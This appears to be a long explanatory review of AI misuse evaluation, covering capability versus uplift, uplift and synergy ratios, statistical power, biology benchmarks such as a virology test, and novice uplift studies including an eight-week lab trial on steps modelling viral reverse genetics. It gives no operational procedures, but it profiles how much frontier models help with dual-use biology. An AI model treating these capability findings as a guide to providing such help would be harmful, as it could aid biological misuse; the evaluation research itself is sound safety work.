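# What AI models can do and how much they help people misuse them: how each is measured

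## Capability, uplift and harm: three different measurements

Misuse evaluation is a part of AI safety research that tries to measure how much an AI model could help people do serious harm. It mostly tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of the work concerns biological attacks and cyberattacks. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes, think tanks and universities run their own. The results concern three different quantities, capability, uplift and harm, and a high result for one is weak evidence of a high result for the next.

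*Capability* is what a model can do on a task when testers give it the task directly, with good prompts and suitable tools. Researchers call getting the best performance from a model *elicitation*, and they usually record the result as a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, other resources being equal. To measure it, researchers compare people who work with the AI to a *control group* that works without it. *Realised harm* is the damage people actually do with a model's help, such as a theft or an intrusion into a hospital's network. Nobody can run an experiment on realised harm, so the evidence has to come from records of real incidents.

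A navigation app that almost always finds the fastest route across a city has high capability. It gives almost no uplift to a taxi driver with thirty years' experience in that city, but a great deal to a visitor who would otherwise be lost. If the visitor is a burglar looking for a particular house and the app gets him there in half the time, the uplift on finding the house is high. But if the door is locked and the alarm is on, the city's burglary figures do not change. A high burglary figure would not prove uplift either, because burglars who know the street work without the app.

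A large experiment also found a gap between capability and uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased AI model and others had only internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. The share of model-assisted work they judged to contain expert-level instruction ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet the team, mostly from Amazon, confirmed "material" uplift only in the radiological field, meaning a gain that was unlikely to be chance and came to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising an earlier plan. The experiment did not measure harm, since nobody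 carried out a plan, and Amazon retrained the model and added filters before the wider release.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, the American research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for differences between successive models. RAND's broad sense is the most useful for measurement, provided that uplift can also be zero or negative.

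### From a model's ability to a victim

A model's capabilities lead to harm only under certain conditions. One is that someone has access to a version of the model that will answer their requests. Developers try to prevent misuse with *safeguards*, such as training models to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and limiting who may use the strongest versions. Safeguards are much less effective for an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download and run. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of such a model can't monitor how people use it or take it back.

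The user also needs some skill with the tool. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One expected little uplift for a complete newcomer to chatbots, but possibly a lot for the same person six months later. The user also needs things a chatbot cannot provide, such as money, equipment, materials, accomplices and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The user must want to do harm, and very few people do. Finally, the target has defences, such as spam filters, software updates and controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

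NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the American standards agency, describes public harm as often the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with. A model can therefore solve one task completely and still leave harm unlikely. Suppose a plot has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole plot succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed doubles that chance, but only to about 6%. If one of the other stages has a one-in-a-thousand chance, say because the material is under guard, the plot's chance of success stays close to zero even after doubling.

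*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), illustrates the same idea with gates and ladders. A harmful outcome is a gate at some height, and each actor has a ladder. The height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. The rungs are resources such as expertise, money, premises, staff and materials. A state or a criminal organisation already has much of its ladder built, while a lone novice has only a rung or two. AI adds rungs, and what matters is the distance that remains. The same model can therefore bring a trained specialist within reach of a gate and leave a beginner far below it, so a claim that a model "gives uplift" is incomplete without the actor and the outcome.

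The ladder comparison can mislead when a resource is missing, because it makes the rungs look interchangeable and resources are not. As CSIS observes, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge, and further explanation won't make up for the lack of one. The chain, where one weak stage holds down the product, describes such cases better. In computer attacks, nearly every stage takes place on a screen, so a model may be able to supply most of what an attacker needs.

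### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

How should one measure the middle quantity? Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from MIT, ask for at least three conditions, all on the same tasks. In the first, people work without AI but with the ordinary tools they would otherwise have, such as web search and documentation. In the second the model works by itself. In the third, people work with the model through the kind of interface they would meet in real use. Write H, AI and HAI for the performance in each. The *uplift ratio* is

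U = HAI / H

and a value of 1 means that the AI made no difference. The *synergy ratio* is

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

where max(H, AI) is whichever of the two did better alone. A value above 1 means that the pair outdid both of its members.

Suppose that 20% of people succeed alone, the model succeeds on 50% of its attempts, and people with the model succeed 60% of the time. Then U is 60/20, or 3, and S is 60/50, or 1.2. Access to the model triples people's success rate, and they also do better than the model alone, perhaps by catching its errors. If people with the model instead succeed 45% of the time, U is still 2.25, a large uplift, but S falls to 0.9, so they do worse than if they had simply copied the model's output. An experiment with only the usual two groups would not show this. It matters for forecasting because when S is below 1, users are not yet getting the full benefit of the model's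 capability, and uplift may rise as they learn, even if the model does not change.

A chatbot cannot do bench work, so for a physical task there may be no AI-alone figure to put in the formula. For some computer tasks, the AI-alone condition may matter most, because an attacker who can leave the whole job to a model does not need synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to specify in advance, and where possible vary, the conditions that could increase uplift: training in using the model, extra software around it, more computing time per answer, specialised retraining, and repeated sessions. They reason that the average result for an untrained volunteer in one sitting is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with months to spare.

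### Ratios and differences

A ratio is easy to grasp and easy to misread. The success rates below are invented.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Gain in percentage points | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 | 200 |
| 0% | 5% | undefined | 5 | 50 |

The first row is more alarming than the second when judged by the ratio, but less alarming when judged by the difference, because the second row has five times as many additional successes. The ratio describes how strongly the model changes what a person can do. It is useful for early warning that a task that was nearly out of reach is coming into reach. The difference, multiplied by the number of people likely to try, gives the number of extra successes to expect. An official deciding how much to spend on defences needs that number, and cannot calculate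 it from the ratio without knowing the starting rate.

In the last row the ratio is undefined because H is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that a person who could not do the task at all now can. They want results with this flag to get the closest scrutiny. This is sound if H really is zero, but in a small study it may only look that way. If one person in ten could do a task unaided, a control group of twenty would still produce no successes about one time in eight, and an ordinary improvement would then show up as an infinite one. It is safer to report the raw counts next to the flag.

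Ratios also have an upper limit. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so if 40% of people manage a task unaided, the ratio can't exceed 2.5. The MIT proposal gives U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. A model that raised success from 15% to 60% would fall short of that threshold, and no model could reach it on a task with an unaided rate above 20%. A sensible threshold would also have to specify a difference between the two rates.

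Vaccaro and colleagues argue that because a ratio has no units, it can be compared across tasks, including those scored on a subjective scale. That holds only if the scale has a true zero. For example, marks of 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 give a ratio of 2. If the same scale ran from 1 to 11, the same work would earn 3 and 5, a ratio of about 1.7.

Some studies report odds instead, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CSIS cites a result in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The success rate itself rises by a smaller factor. A starting rate of 10% would rise to about 34%, and a starting rate of 40% would rise to about 76%.

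### Compared with what?

An uplift ratio depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with a library, 20% with internet search, 35% with last year's AI model and 40% with the new one. The new model's uplift ratio is 4 compared with the library, 2 compared with internet search and a little over 1.1 compared with last year's model. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described this kind of variation, with some studies allowing the control group only basic search and others allowing human experts or other software. Each comparison is legitimate, but readers can do very little with the ratio unless they know which one the study used.

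Control groups in misuse studies usually get ordinary internet access, but this has become harder to provide without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so a control group may get AI help without asking for it. Some participants also cheat, which is easier than in a drug trial because anyone can open a chatbot. Both problems hide uplift. If AI raises success from 20% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group will score 30% and the ratio of the two groups' success rates will be 2 instead of 3. Paskov and colleagues collected remedies, including laptops that block AI sites and an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Results for the AI group can also be affected,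 because a company may update its model partway through a study. One interviewee had seen what was nominally the same model begin to refuse requests that it used to answer.

Policy documents discuss the same question as *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. NIST's draft guideline covers only marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that an analysis of marginal risk should do six things: identify the threat and who is behind it, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier analyses of open-weight models against this list and found six incomplete. Several showed that a model could produce something dangerous but did not establish whether people could already find it with a web search.

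Marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk, but it can mislead when the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, every release looks like a small increase, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, worry that a company might measure itself against a rival and relax its own safeguards because the rival's are weaker. The comparison with existing models may be the relevant one for a release decision, but judging whether AI as a whole has made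 an attack easier requires a baseline without AI.

### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen or break into a power station. They use *proxy tasks* instead, which are safe substitutes such as growing a harmless organism, attacking a simulated network, or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. The students or professionals who take part are also proxies, because they don't have an attacker's motives.

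In the interviews, practitioners worried about *validity*, which is whether success on the proxy predicts success on the real thing. One who was designing a cybersecurity study asked who would care about the uplift if the simulated environment was unrealistic. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to an outcome does not rule out uplift on other routes. NIST notes the opposite error, in which an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that does not appear under more realistic conditions. A short PREreview commentary on the MIT paper adds that laboratory sessions are rushed, whereas a real attacker might work with a model for weeks and split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

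Vaccaro and colleagues propose choosing proxies by measurement instead of intuition. They would describe every task by a list of features (their example has 18, including complexity, the expertise required and the time horizon), calculate how similar two tasks are, and then check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. They acknowledge that the proposal is at an early stage. In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to its target has an 88% chance of being valid, but the constants behind that figure are illustrative, and the same formula would give a proxy with no similarity a 68% chance. Their standard for a good proxy is also inconsistent. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix it needs only a correlation of 0.25, which amounts to about 6% of the variation. A harder problem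 is that checking a proxy against its target means measuring the target, which nobody may do for the most dangerous tasks. Researchers can test the method on pairs of safe tasks, but then have to extrapolate to the dangerous ones.

They also propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores by statistical regression, so that a company could reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast looks worrying. This would help a lot, because a trial takes months and models change faster than that. But their own table of public misuse studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from different tasks and scoring methods, which seem too few and too varied to support a trustworthy forecast.

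### What a null result means

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Under that rule, the standard formula shows that a study needs about 160 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 60% in the table above, and about 620 in each to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 6%. With ten people in each group, the chance of detecting even the rise from 40% to 60% is at most about one in seven.

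The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list include one with only eight participants per condition, one with ten, and a RAND comparison of 15 teams planning fictional biological attacks, which found a non-significant ratio of 0.94. Results from small samples also vary more. The table gives a significant ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a task of drafting acquisition plans, and a non-significant 1.5 for the same model in a later report, on what the table describes as the same task.

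"No significant difference" means that the data do not rule out chance, not that AI had no effect. If four of ten people succeed without AI and six of another ten succeed with it, the difference is far from significant, but its 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effects that the data leave plausible, runs roughly from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 63. A study this small could hardly have detected a dangerous effect, so its result is weak evidence of safety. The width of the interval also matters for the 153-person laboratory trial in which, CSIS reports, AI had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure.

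Vaccaro and colleagues argue that misuse studies, unlike most behavioural science, should worry more about missing a real effect than about a false discovery, because overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They propose that researchers decide on the smallest effect that would matter and recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it. To support a claim that a model makes no important difference, they propose an *equivalence test*. The researcher states beforehand how large a gain would be tolerable, say 10 percentage points, and then has to show that the true effect lies inside that limit. A small, noisy study can't pass this test just by failing to find an effect. With an unaided success rate of 40% and a limit of 10 points either way, a study needs about 620 people per group to have a 95% chance of passing when there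 is truly no effect. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants altogether.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold for new claims that AI has an effect, 0.5% instead of 5%, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. A stricter threshold also misses more real effects. The study with 160 people per group, which had a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, would have about a 78% chance under this rule. That trade-off may be reasonable for a general claim about AI and human performance, but it looks wrong for a warning about mass casualties. Similar caution applies to the Amazon experiment. Gupta and colleagues tightened the significance test to allow for their many comparisons and also required two separate comparisons to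 pass. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks, and in chemistry a gain in the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold. The lack of confirmed uplift in the three fields therefore doesn't show that there was none.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with volunteers, goes further and rejects the pursuit of statistical power altogether. It concludes that an uplift study should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is the better way to learn why people get stuck and whether the AI helps them continue. But a company that has tied its safeguards to a threshold, as Amazon had, does need a yes-or-no answer, and it needs to know how often the study behind that answer would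 be wrong.

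## Novices answering biology questions with and without AI

Most biology benchmarks for AI models are written exams, and some test theory. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about the concepts behind such weapons, while human experts scored 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Exams like this stop being informative once every good model gets nearly full marks. This has happened to most published multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, but not to the Virology Capabilities Test.

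That test has 322 questions on practical virology, such as working out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, wrote it to cover methods with both good and harmful uses, and left out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, usually four to ten, and the person or model taking the test earns credit only for picking exactly the correct ones. Random guessing would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right and 0.1% of the ten-statement ones, so a score that would be poor on an ordinary exam can still reflect a lot of knowledge.

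In the 2025 result that made the test well known, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. On the matched questions, o3 beat 94% of the virologists. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the first model to pass the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published the comparison. Other tests of the period showed similar progress. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight benchmarks and found that the top score on the text-only virology questions had more than quadrupled.

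Scores have kept rising since, though more slowly. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 52%, and SecureBio found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The latest score, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is about 61% for the model OpenAI released on 17 November. The expert baseline is 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, which suggests that models are not merely good at exams. It also improved slightly on a companion test about human pathogens, but scored lower on two others, about molecular biology and very specialised knowledge.

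These scores exclude questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user would get from it. Excluding refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions but still ranked above GPT-5.5, which refused almost none, because Opus 4's score was based only on the few questions it answered. If those questions were easier than the rest, the ranking is a poor comparison of the two models.

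The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results on more than 280 biology questions that the institute wrote privately. The questions are open-ended, so guessing helps little. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and by 2025 they exceeded it by up to 60%, which works out to a score of about 61%. The institute also gave models search and software tools and asked them to design plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the component sequences online from a general description, but they struggled to complete a whole design. For instance, they joined the parts in the wrong order.

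That result is now a year old. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) introduced a test of a different long task, rebuilding a specialised biological AI program from limited public information. Some developers withhold details of such programs to prevent misuse, but this does little if an agent can work out the missing details. SecureBio, which helped to build the test, found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, sometimes doing better than the original program. Rebuilding software is different from designing DNA, so the plasmid result may still hold, but it would be unwise to cite it as a limit on today's models.

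### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

These scores are all for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public study of how untrained people do on the same kind of question when they use the models. "In silico" means on a computer rather than at a laboratory bench. The team came mostly from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and from SecureBio. They defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

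The study used eight sets of tasks. Six were sets of questions: the Virology Capabilities Test, the three companion tests already mentioned, a set of practical research questions called LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The other two were long assignments that required some programming as well as biology. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest assignment.

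Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds such as English, psychology or film, worked on the written questions over two months. Each alternated between questions with AI and questions without it, so the comparison was largely between the same people's results with and without AI. Another 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long assignments. They usually did one each, and each person worked either only with AI or only without it.

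In the AI condition, participants could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. Earlier studies had mostly tested one model at a time, but a real user can compare answers from several. Participants in the control condition could search the internet but were told to avoid Google's AI summaries. Every half hour, participants in both conditions recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

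### What the AI added

The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes this odds ratio as novices with AI being 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy after statistical adjustment was about three and a half times as high, at a little over 17% compared with about 5%. That is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval would be substantial. On the adjusted figures, novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

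The raw scores on individual tests were often higher. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, an uplift ratio of 5.4. On the human pathogen test, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%, a smaller ratio of 4 but a larger gain in percentage points. The unaided virology score is about what random guessing would score on the shorter questions, so an hour and a half of web searching seems to have given people who didn't know the field almost no help. Several said so in their notes. One found the available sources far too complex to understand, and another resorted to Reddit.

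AI improved results on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the 13-hour assignment, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed the hardest part, finding the right source, by giving every participant the paper on which the assignment was based. Participants then only had to read it carefully. One person in the control group remarked that a chatbot seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved looking things up. The explanation is plausible, but only about 15 people did this assignment across both conditions, so a moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

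The other programming set contained three tasks. On one, the average score rose from 17% to 78%, the largest effect in the study. On another, nobody in either group scored any points, which shows only that the task was too hard for these people with these models.

Participants with AI were also more confident, and their confidence was somewhat more justified. When they said they were completely certain, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for participants without AI, so both groups were badly overconfident. A novice who feels sure of a model's wrong answer cannot discover the error from the conversation alone.

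### Why the models often did better by themselves

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models alone on the same kinds of question. On most tests where they could compare the two, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using AI. The gap was widest in molecular biology, where the best model scored 49% and the novices 25%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. On LAB-Bench the scores were 60% and 42%, a ratio of about 0.7. On the human pathogen test, the novices scored almost exactly the same as the average model.

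On these tasks, benchmarks mostly overestimated what people can achieve with AI. The researchers had initially worried that benchmarks might underestimate it, because a benchmark usually gives a model a single attempt at each question, whereas a determined person can argue with the model for hours, ask follow-up questions and consult a second model.

Part of the reason seems to be that novices did not trust the models enough. They often tried to check the answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe when two disagreed. One participant researched a laboratory detail after Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on it. Checking is sensible, but someone who can't judge the evidence may well replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

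The percentages for these habits are rough. They come from an AI model that read participants' notes. They also only make sense as fractions of 77, but the study had 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the novices, because they had to choose among five models without knowing which would do best on each test. But o3 was one of the models they could use, and it scored 43.8% on the full virology test, well above the novices' 27.7%, so many of them would have done better by copying its answers.

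Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. Novices with AI scored 28% on it, compared with 21% for the best model alone and 11% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. The comparison used only 18 questions, with one participant on each. The team stopped collecting data on this set early because some participants had found the questions posted in full on the internet. The novices could also search the web, while the models answered from a single prompt.

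A novice who pasted an exam question into a model and copied out the reply would get the same score as the model. An uplift study of this kind therefore mainly measures how much of the model's ability is lost when a novice uses it. Models have improved considerably since the participants used them in 2025, so a repeat with current ones would probably find higher scores for assisted novices, perhaps much higher.

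### Weaknesses of the study

All the results on the written questions come from only ten people. Together they answered about 200 different questions, which gives a good estimate of how much AI helped those ten but is less informative about novices in general. They were also not typical newcomers, because some participants in the study, though new to biology, had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. One person's notes from a control task mention past laboratory work, which fits poorly with the definition of a novice.

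The ten also alternated between conditions by a fixed rule rather than at random, so they could work out which condition came next. Whatever they learned with AI could carry over to a later question without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it was. Other features of the design could have exaggerated the benefit. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and those who expected to have one for the next question may not have tried very hard without it. They earned 28 dollars an hour however well they did, and could stop when they felt they were no longer making progress. The flat pay did remove most of the reason to cheat. For the long assignments, the team assigned people at random, but with about 15 participants per task, one group could still have ended up with the better programmers by chance.

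I don't expect these problems to explain a rise from 5% to 28%. They matter more for the claim that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. Novices scored 27.7% on virology and experts 22.2%, and on human pathogens they scored 41.3% and 31.0%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. With three to six times as long, the virologists might well have closed the 5.5-point gap. The experts also worked without AI. Specialists can use the same models, so the result does not show that a novice is now as capable as a specialist. In molecular biology, the experts scored higher despite having less time, at 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

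Most participants reported little difficulty with the models' safeguards, in the sense that their written notes contained no complaint about them.

### From exam scores to real-world risk

The study's largest limitation, shared by every benchmark in this section, is that it measures how well questions about biology are answered rather than the ability to do biology. In an exam question, the problem is already identified and described, and the right answer is usually among the options. At a bench, someone first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough for a model to help.

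*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of the field, focuses mainly on what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years.

In November 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) accepts that such laboratories reduce the practical skill a user needs, which makes both risky work and useful research easier. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and the experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that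 the AutoDNA paper neither shows that novices could do dangerous work this way nor measures how much help they would get.

Developers have begun to add tests that are more like real research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because older benchmarks use tidy images selected for publication and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also published results from a simulated laboratory project, lasting several weeks, in which the model had to plan experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. The added realism has not made results easier to interpret, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift" in the simulation (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

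In the same document, OpenAI describes asking two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new biological threats when given only brief, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. They judged it weak at this and said it struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. But an early version of the same model scored almost three times the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test. Both results can be right, because recognising correct statements about a known problem is a different ability from thinking of a new one. Like the exam scores, the two experts' impressions don't measure risk, and an attacker may not need a new idea.

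Some evidence falls between exams and bench work. CSIS's figure of 4.7 for non-experts writing laboratory protocols comes from the UK institute, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. It is close to the odds ratio in Zhang and colleagues' study, although these non-experts had to produce their own plan instead of choosing from a list. The institute checked its scoring by having some protocols carried out in a laboratory, but the non-experts themselves only wrote them. In the 153-person laboratory trial with the null result, novices did the bench work themselves, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given them wrong advice.

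## Novices in a biology laboratory for eight weeks

Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the 153-person trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial was randomised, meaning that chance decided who got the AI, so the groups differed only by chance and in their access to the AI.

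The participants were adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They attempted five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two were pipetting, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The team used low-risk materials and a virus that cannot replicate on its own.

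Staff taught participants only laboratory safety. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) and could try each task as often as they liked.

The study randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using such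 models. Only four people in the control group admitted to using AI during the study, so the blocking seems to have worked. Excluding those four changes none of the conclusions.

Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who judged their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code names, two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, and the assessors measured them against fixed criteria. The team had also pre-registered the trial, putting the main outcome on public record before the work began. It registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. Keeping the analysts unaware was useful because the plans had to change, and a change would look suspicious if the people making it had known which group it favoured. After the last session, for instance, the team lowered the threshold for success in virus production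 to what its own staff could achieve.

### Four successes against five

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio, which the paper calls a risk ratio, was therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

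The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer in the control group, the AI group would have been ahead, with a ratio of 1.23. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test. That is 17% of the AI group, or about 2.6 times the control group's rate.

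Active Site explains the low numbers by noting that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. That is only roughly right, because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. Nine people in the control group produced virus and 14 completed the cloning task. If these successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have done both, but at least five did. Much of the result therefore depended on a few able or persistent people and the group they were randomly assigned to.

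The result is more informative as a difference than as a ratio. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of such novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. The trial also makes a fivefold uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues' example threshold, very unlikely for these people and models. It can't rule out a twofold uplift, which would matter if many people were trying.

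### Results on the separate tasks

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, and on four of the five the AI group did better.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) | Uplift ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
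| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, so chance alone would produce an advantage at least that large about 6% of the time. The team used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI and makes it easier to reach significance than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the advantage in cell culture was significant, with 80% of those who had AI succeeding, compared with 62.5% of those who didn't. Comparing only the people who stayed can bias the result, because AI might affect who stays, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people.

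The AI group also tended to complete cell culture sooner, by about six days on average over the study period, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI "did improve" performance on this task. That seems likely, but the result for all 153 participants doesn't support so strong a claim. They did not correct for testing several tasks, and comparing more tasks makes it more likely that at least one will show a benefit by chance.

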